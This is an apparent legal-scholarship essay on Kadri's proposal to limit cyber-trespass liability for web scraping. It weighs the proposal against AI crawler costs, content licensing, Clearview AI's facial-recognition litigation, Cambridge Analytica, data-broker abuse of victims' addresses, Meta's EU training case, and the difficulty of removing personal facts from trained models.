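Under Kadri's framework, the second developer has not committed cyber-trespass. This holds even if the developer ignores a cease-and-desist letter or registers an account to read the members' threads, since anybody else could register. The forum can block the crawler, limit how many pages it loads and close the accounts it uses. The forum can also keep its licensing deal. Kadri would dislike the selectivity, but the proposed amendment removes the threat of a trespass suit and does not require the forum to treat developers equally.

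The developer faces more risk under contract law. Registering probably means accepting the terms, so the forum could sue for breach if it can show damage. A court that followed Alsup's reasoning in the X case might enforce a rule against flooding the site but hold the ban on training preempted, because the gardeners own their posts and the forum has only a non-exclusive licence to them. Other judges might enforce both. If the developer got past a CAPTCHA, the forum could also try a claim under section 1201, but it would need to show that the CAPTCHA protected its members' copyrighted posts with the members' authority.

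Copyright law governs whether the developer may train on the posts. A member who wrote a long guide to pruning roses could claim infringement, and the developer would answer that training is fair use. The forum could bring that claim only for posts whose copyright it owns. Copyright does not protect the facts in a post, such as that roses need pruning. Kadri's framework does not address fair use, so even if the forum has no trespass claim under it, the developer could still be liable for copyright infringement. Personal details in the threads raise a separate problem, which Kadri would leave to privacy law.

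### The cost of being crawled

Kadri's articles treat most scraping as cheap for the site, which was easier to assume in 2021. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported in April 2025 that the bandwidth used to download its images and video had grown by 50% since January 2024, largely because of bots. Bots made about 35% of page views but caused 65% of its most expensive traffic. People tend to read popular pages, which Wikimedia can serve cheaply from copies stored near them. Crawlers also read obscure pages, and those requests go to its main data centres.

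Smaller institutions have had worse trouble. According to Authors Alliance, a scraping operation overwhelmed the University of North Carolina's library catalogue in December 2024 with hundreds of simultaneous queries. Two months later, bots scraping images from Discover Life, a biodiversity database, slowed it to a halt. It is not clear that AI developers ran either operation, but losing access harmed researchers whoever was responsible.

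Trespass to chattels can cover such cases. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), a former employee sent thousands of critical emails to Intel's staff. The California Supreme Court held that Intel had no claim because the emails neither damaged its computers nor impaired their functioning. A crawler that crashes a catalogue would meet that test, but one that only slightly raises the monthly bill might not.

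The hard case is a site that many crawlers overload together. In *eBay v. Bidder's Edge* (2000), a federal court ordered an auction search service to stop crawling eBay even though its requests made up at most about 1.5% of the site's load. The judge feared that others would follow and that their combined traffic would harm the site. That reasoning fits AI crawling well, but *Hamidi* makes it risky to rely on in California without evidence of actual or threatened impairment.

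Authors Alliance cites the X litigation as a sign that courts already demand such evidence. The example is awkward because Alsup later let X's server claims proceed on fuller allegations. Still, requiring harm is compatible with Kadri's position. In practice, though, a small library may not know who ran the bots, and if it finds out, it can rarely afford to sue an AI company.

### Who can afford a licence

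Kadri's typical scraper was a start-up or a researcher facing a dominant platform. An AI developer may be far richer than the site it crawls, in which case a right of access looks more like a subsidy to the stronger party. It would seem only fair for the companies that copy Discover Life's images to pay it.

Reddit is a less sympathetic case. According to Novaknown, Google reportedly pays about $60 million a year for its Reddit licence, which Google's search business takes in about every two hours. A university laboratory could not pay even a small fraction of that. The licence also bars Google from letting third parties extract and sell the content, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Amends Lawsuit Against SerpApi Over Licensed Content* (2026). A developer that cannot afford a Reddit licence may therefore be unable to get the posts through Google either.

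Buying the search results directly is also difficult. Novaknown reports that Google's Custom Search service allows at most 10,000 queries a day, is closed to new customers and will shut in January 2027. Google's interface for searching the full web is open only to partners. SerpApi charges $9 to $25 per thousand searches, compared with Google's $5, and customers pay more because Google won't sell them the volume they need. Kadri worried about this kind of control over rivals, and a legal right to punish scrapers would strengthen it.

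Paid licences can still be justified. Reddit pays to host and protect an enormous archive, and licensing revenue gives it a reason to keep that archive open to readers. But Reddit's users wrote most of it, and the fees go to Reddit rather than to them. The case for licensing is stronger when the site commissions the work, as a newspaper does, or when the fee covers costs imposed by crawling. Offering licences to every developer at a published price would also meet much of Kadri's objection to selective access, though a high enough price would still exclude smaller developers.

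### If a website is a backpack

Atkinson's *In the Mood to Exclude* argues that the law has already conceded too much to scrapers. Courts tend to focus on the copied text, which the site still has, and on whether the servers were harmed. Atkinson would have them consider the website as a whole, as personal property made up of its domain, servers and content. On this view, a bot that gets past a serious technical barrier interferes with the website, just as a stranger who opens someone's backpack to copy a poem interferes with the backpack, even though the poem is still there.

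Atkinson also argues that trespass to chattels should cover a broader range of harm, including lost revenue. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American tort law, recognizes a loss in the value of property as well as damage to its condition. If a chatbot answers from an article and readers stop visiting, the website loses advertising and subscriptions even though its servers are undamaged. Atkinson limits the proposal to tort law and expressly does not call for criminalizing scraping, so it avoids Kadri's objection to prison for reading a public page.

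Kadri's reasoning suggests several answers, though Kadri wrote before Atkinson and did not address the argument. Unlike a private backpack, a news site displays its articles to attract strangers. Kadri's points about malls and fences also apply, because calling a site property does not settle how far the state should help its owner keep people out.

Treating lost value as grounds for trespass is the more serious difficulty. Atkinson is surely right that a publisher can be ruined without a server failing, and that a law concerned only with harm to servers would miss this injury. But Autoslash also threatened the value of car-rental websites by showing their customers where to find a lower price. If diverted revenue is enough for trespass, rental companies could have sued over the competition that Kadri wants to protect. Atkinson could narrow the claim to services that replace the site's own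 work, such as a chatbot that supplies the substance of an article. That would protect Autoslash, but the case would then depend on what the scraper did with the text. Engelmayer has already held that copyright law preempts Reddit's unfair-competition claim because that claim was essentially about copying.

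## Clearview AI and the privacy of information that is already public

Copyright and contract law offer little help to a person whose complaint is that strangers can identify them. Clearview AI copied photographs from Facebook, YouTube, Twitter and other sites to build a facial-recognition tool. A police officer uploads a picture of an unknown person, and the software finds matching photos that can lead to a name and social-media accounts. By the time *Digital Gatekeepers* appeared, the company had collected more than 3 billion photos and had hundreds of customers. Its chief executive at first called the product "strictly for law enforcement", but the legal scholar Benjamin Sobel notes that private companies also used it to monitor their premises, and some individuals used it to vet dinner dates.

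Kadri calls Clearview "a cautionary tale" for anyone who wants to remove trespass liability from public websites. The photos were already public, and the harm came from putting them together. Kadri borrows a comparison from the technology scholar danah boyd, that people in a locker room know others are present but would still object if somebody stared at them while they dressed. Kadri also thinks facial recognition is dangerous whether or not it works, because an accurate match takes away a person's anonymity in public and a false one casts suspicion on an innocent person.

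Kadri asks Congress for laws that identify specific harms from collecting and using data, including public data. He warns against assuming that every use is harmful, because platforms could then invoke privacy where little is at stake. He also wants to avoid compliance costs that only the largest companies can bear. He wants the rules to bind platforms too, and Facebook's conduct shows why. It asked about 1.5 million people for their email passwords, supposedly to verify their accounts, then copied their contact lists and used them to improve its advertising. As of 2021, Kadri could find no legal consequence beyond an investigation by New York's attorney general.

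### What restrained Clearview

The platforms first tried to control access. In early 2020 Twitter, YouTube, LinkedIn and Venmo sent Clearview cease-and-desist letters. Clearview replied that it had a First Amendment right to public information and carried on. By 2025 its database held more than 60 billion images, according to National Law Review, which lists Venmo among the sources. The letters may have slowed collection on particular sites, but they clearly did not stop it. The people in the photographs could not enforce the platforms' terms themselves. Sobel proposes a new tort that would let ordinary users sue over bad-faith breaches of a site's terms, so that their protection would at least not depend on the platform's willingness to go to court.

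Illinois privacy law achieved more. The state's Biometric Information Privacy Act requires companies to get written consent before collecting a faceprint, the set of measurements that identifies a face, and it lets individuals sue. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sued Clearview in state court with other groups, including organizations that support survivors of domestic violence and sexual assault. In a 2022 settlement, Clearview agreed to permanently stop offering its faceprint database to most private companies and individuals nationwide, and to deny state and local police in Illinois access for five years. It could keep the database and continue selling to police elsewhere.

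A separate federal class action has gone badly for the people in the photographs. In March 2025 Judge Sharon Johnson Coleman approved a settlement that gave them a 23% stake in Clearview. She valued the stake at $51.75 million, as Bloomberg Tax's *Clearview AI Gets Settlement Approved in Face-Scan Privacy Case* (2025) reports, though its value could rise or fall with the company's. Wainer points out in *Take It at Face Value* that Clearview's success depends on the same harms the class sued over. A bipartisan coalition of states objected that the deal did not stop Clearview from using class members' faces. The states wanted at least a nationwide opt-out, according to Bloomberg Law's *Clearview AI Biometric Deal Faces Renewed Pushback From States* (2025).

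Two class members appealed, and the Seventh Circuit undid the settlement in July 2026 in *In re: Clearview AI, Inc. Consumer Privacy Litigation* (Hamilton, 2026). Duane Morris' *Seventh Circuit Undoes Novel Privacy Class Settlement* (2026) explains that the court did so because the nationwide class had no separate representative in the negotiations. Each member of that class would have received a single share, while all four representatives who agreed to the deal belonged to state groups with better terms. The ruling left the class without money or an order against Clearview.

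European regulators reached firmer conclusions but have had trouble enforcing them. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to personal data even when it is public. Italy, Greece and France each fined Clearview €20 million in 2022, and the Dutch regulator fined it €30.5 million in 2024. Several also ordered it to delete their residents' data. Clearview has no office in the EU and denies that the law applies to it. In Britain, the Information Commissioner fined it about £7.5 million in 2022, but a tribunal overturned the fine the next year because Clearview's customers were foreign law-enforcement bodies. In October 2025, a higher tribunal held that British data-protection law applied to the company and sent the case back to the lower tribunal.

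Privacy law has therefore restrained Clearview more than access control has, mainly by limiting who may buy its product, but neither has made the company give up its collection. This supports Kadri's view that gatekeeper rights are a poor substitute for privacy law, but it also shows that much would depend on the quality of the privacy law that replaced them.

### Clearview's First Amendment defence

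Clearview defended itself in Illinois with an argument uncomfortably close to Kadri's. If people have a constitutional interest in accessing information that is already public, a company that collects and analyses public photographs would seem to have the same interest. A law requiring consent from everyone pictured would make that analysis practically impossible.

Two trial judges rejected the defence. In 2021 Judge Pamela Meyerson, who heard the ACLU's case, accepted that making faceprints had some First Amendment protection. But she found that the consent rule passed intermediate scrutiny, under which a law can be upheld if it serves an important public interest and does not restrict much more speech than it needs to. In 2022 Judge Coleman reached the same result in the class action, reasoning that the biometric data Clearview extracted from public photographs was not itself public.

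Coleman's distinction works less well for text than for faces. A post about a divorce or an illness states the sensitive fact directly, so a developer that copies it extracts nothing hidden. The developer could object to a law against copying the post as Clearview did, by arguing that it restricts access to public information.

Part of the answer is that Kadri objects on constitutional grounds to a law that covers every website and leaves the decision to the site's owner, whereas the Illinois statute covers one kind of data and leaves the decision to the person pictured. A judge could strike down the first kind of law and uphold the second without contradiction.

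But the Supreme Court has also protected people who repeat sensitive facts from public sources. In *Cox Broadcasting v. Cohn* (1975), it held that a television station could not be liable for broadcasting the name of a woman who had been raped and killed, because the name appeared in public court records. Even a narrow, well-meant privacy law can fail under that precedent, and the precedent is harder for Kadri to dismiss because he argues that public information is valuable.

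### Cambridge Analytica and *The Great Scrape*

*Storming Zuckerberg's Castle*, by the law professor Anupam Chander, is a largely sympathetic reply to *Digital Gatekeepers*. Chander agrees that property rights should not give companies absolute control over their servers, but he worries about what outsiders do with personal data once they have it. His example is Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy.

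In 2014, between 250,000 and 270,000 Facebook users used an app offered by Aleksandr Kogan, a researcher at the University of Cambridge. The app collected information about them and their Facebook friends. Kogan passed the data to a company connected with Cambridge Analytica, which tried to use it to target political advertising in 2016. Chander doubts that the targeting worked. Facebook nevertheless paid $5 billion to settle with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, and $100 million to settle with the securities regulator.

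The example better illustrates the risks of Kadri's interoperability plan than those of scraping public pages, since the data came through an app that Facebook had allowed onto its platform. It is also weak support for gatekeeper rights, because Facebook's terms already prohibited Kogan from passing the data on, and Chander acknowledges that Facebook failed to enforce them. Still, the aftermath supports Chander's caution. Facebook demanded that the data be deleted, and Kogan and the consultancy's parent company certified that they had deleted it, but the FTC later alleged that others still held the data or "data models based on this data".

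Chander points out that a large platform's records cover people in many countries, so access that American law permits, or even requires, may violate privacy law elsewhere. Kadri mostly leaves this problem aside. It matters for AI training too, because developers who crawl the web seldom know where the people whose information they collect live. Chander asks in passing whether a company should be able to train its AI on LinkedIn's public network but does not answer.

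Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog, both American privacy scholars, are much less willing to presume that access should be open. In *The Great Scrape* (2025), they argue that scraping personal data violates almost every principle underlying privacy laws. Scrapers do not tell people what they have taken or ask for their consent. They collect as much as they can, although under privacy law companies are generally supposed to collect only what they need, and they use the data for purposes people never expected. Solove and Hartzog deny that public availability excuses any of this. They accept that scraping helps search engines, archives and research, but they want privacy law to govern it.

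Kadri agrees with Solove and Hartzog that people can suffer harm from the use of public data, but he would leave public pages open by default and regulate particular harms, whereas they would make mass scrapers justify themselves from the start. Kadri's approach is better for researchers who copy a few thousand listings to look for discrimination. But a rule that applies only after a specific harm may come too late when a company copies billions of pages. Clearview, for example, had 3 billion photos before most people had heard of it.

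Solove and Hartzog also treat protection against scraping as part of a website's duty to secure personal data. That is reasonable for someone who doesn't want their profile scraped, but it would give platforms a legal reason to block everyone, including the researchers Kadri wants to protect. A regulator would have to distinguish real security measures from excuses, which can be difficult, as LinkedIn's sale of access to the same profiles shows.

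### Data brokers and the value of being hard to find

Kadri's later work starts from people who need to stay hidden. *Brokered Abuse* (2024), a book chapter that first appeared as an article in 2023, concerns data brokers, companies that collect personal information from many sources and sell it. Brokers destroy obscurity, the protection people have when information about them is hard to find or piece together. A woman's address may be in a property register, her employer on a company website and her sister's name in an old announcement. A broker puts all three on one page and sells it to any buyer.

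Liam Youens bought Amy Boyer's work address from a data broker for $109 and shot her dead there. In 2013, another man bought federal judge Timothy Corrigan's home address for less than $2 and fired at the house, missing the judge's head by 1.6 inches. Kadri concedes that brokers also help people trace relatives, detect fraud and check whether an acquaintance has a criminal record.

Existing laws leave large gaps. Some punish brokers only if they mean to cause harm, which gives them a reason not to ask why a customer wants an address. California's main privacy law exempts much publicly available information. The state lets abuse victims demand that brokers hide their addresses and phone numbers, but victims have to approach each broker separately and repeat the request. Kadri, who writes partly from experience as an abuse victim, argues that this process can bring back the trauma.

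In 2026 Kadri, Chinmayi Sharma and Sam Adler proposed a system in which a victim would make a single request by submitting a sworn statement to a government agency, with no police report required. The agency would keep a register of coded identifiers, which brokers would check against their own records without seeing the rest of the register. Brokers would have to stop selling or publishing identifiable information about anyone who matched, including indirect clues such as a flatmate's address. They would also have to check new data as it arrived and alert the companies that had supplied or bought the old data. Victims could sue a broker that failed to comply.

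The proposal covers public records, so it raises the constitutional problem. *Brokered Abuse* conceded that brokers could plausibly invoke older cases on public information and left most of the issue for later. Sharma, Kadri and Adler argue that a broker's file might not count as speech under the First Amendment, because it supplies facts to a customer, as a navigation chart does, without contributing to public debate. If a court disagrees, they would treat the file as commercial speech, which gets weaker protection. As a last resort, they argue that a law confined to abuse victims would survive even the strictest test, because it protects people's lives and goes little further than necessary.

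The last argument is the most persuasive, because the danger is grave and the remedy limited. The other two may apply too broadly. Under them, hiQ would also have a weak constitutional claim to LinkedIn's public profiles, because it sold facts about individuals to private customers. The journalist described at the start of *Platforms as Blackacres* would still have a strong claim. An AI developer falls somewhere between hiQ and the journalist, since it sells a product, but one that millions of people use to learn and argue about public affairs.

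This work mostly completes Kadri's earlier position, which always included a privacy law. He does not now ask to bring back trespass liability for public pages, and *Brokered Abuse* mentions gatekeeper rights only as one of several restrictions that brokers can easily avoid. The 2026 system is less ambitious than the comprehensive law he wanted in 2021, since it protects only one group from one industry. It fills only a small part of the gap that his amendment to the CFAA would leave.

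*The One-Stop-Shop Is One Step in the Right Direction*, a response to the 2026 proposal, makes a similar complaint. It welcomes the single request but objects that individuals would still have to ask for protection, while social networks, banks and insurers could go on collecting the data that brokers later sell. It prefers rules that limit companies to the data they need and to the purpose for which they collected it. It also suggests that such rules would mostly avoid the First Amendment problem, since they do not target truthful information based on its content. Congress nearly passed such bills in 2022 and 2024. A purpose limit would affect AI training far more than a register of abuse victims would, because people rarely post holiday photos or restaurant reviews so that a company can train a model.

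### Meta and its own users' posts

A German case is a good test of Kadri's claim that platforms escape their own privacy rules. Meta announced that it would train AI on public posts by adult Facebook and Instagram users in the EU, and a consumer organization from North Rhine-Westphalia asked the Higher Regional Court in Cologne to stop the training. Cyber-trespass law would not have helped, because Meta owns the servers, but the GDPR still required Meta to show a lawful basis for using the posts.

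The court still refused an injunction in May 2025. After a summary review, it accepted that Meta's legitimate interest in training outweighed its users' interests. The posts were already public, and search engines could find them. Meta had told users about the plan and let them object or make their posts private. It also said it removed identifiers such as names and email addresses from the training data.

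The ruling supports Kadri's view that privacy law can cover conduct that trespass law does not. But it also shows that a platform can be subject to privacy law and still have an advantage over its rivals. Meta could notify users inside its own apps and give them a form for objecting. An outside developer that scraped the same posts could argue that they were public, but it would have no easy way to contact the people who wrote them. A privacy rule based on notice and objection may therefore favour the company that already holds the data, one of the outcomes Kadri wanted Congress to avoid.

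The safeguards were also weaker for people without an account. If a friend had described their illness in a public post, they would not have received Meta's notice and might never learn that the post existed.

### Removing a person from a model

The register that Sharma, Kadri and Adler propose could work reasonably well before training. A developer could check its training text against the register's coded identifiers and remove passages about registered people, as a broker would screen new records. Free text would be harder to screen than a broker's labelled files, because a post may identify somebody as "the new nurse at the school" without giving a name. The developer would also need to repeat the check for each new dataset.

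The two cases differ much more after training. A broker has an entry for each person and can hide it. A language model stores what it has learned across billions of numerical values, and no single part of the model holds one woman's address. Researchers are working on ways to remove particular facts from models, but it is hard to confirm that a fact is gone. Retraining without the text that contained it is more reliable, but few developers would do that for one request.

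The proposed system does not strictly require deletion, however. It forbids brokers from disclosing identifiable information, and a company running a chatbot could similarly block answers that reveal a registered person's address. But users can sometimes get around such filters, and an abuser might infer from a refusal that the person had registered. Filters would also fail for models that anyone can download, since the developer cannot update the copies. If a chatbot searches the web while it answers, the best protection is still to make the broker take down the page.

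Facial recognition is closer to data brokerage, because Clearview can delete a stored faceprint. But to block new photos of the same person, it would need to keep a faceprint to compare them with. An abuse victim who wanted those photos blocked would therefore have to trust Clearview with the data she wanted deleted.

Regulators can also order a company to delete the models it trained on people's data. In 2021 the FTC made Everalbum, a photo-storage company, delete facial-recognition models that it had developed with users' photos, as well as some of the photos. Such an order deals with the problem Chander describes, in which a company deletes the data but keeps what it learned from it. It is a plausible response to a small company that deceived its users. If a general-purpose model that millions of people rely on was trained on some of their public posts, a regulator would find it much harder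 to order the model's deletion on that ground.
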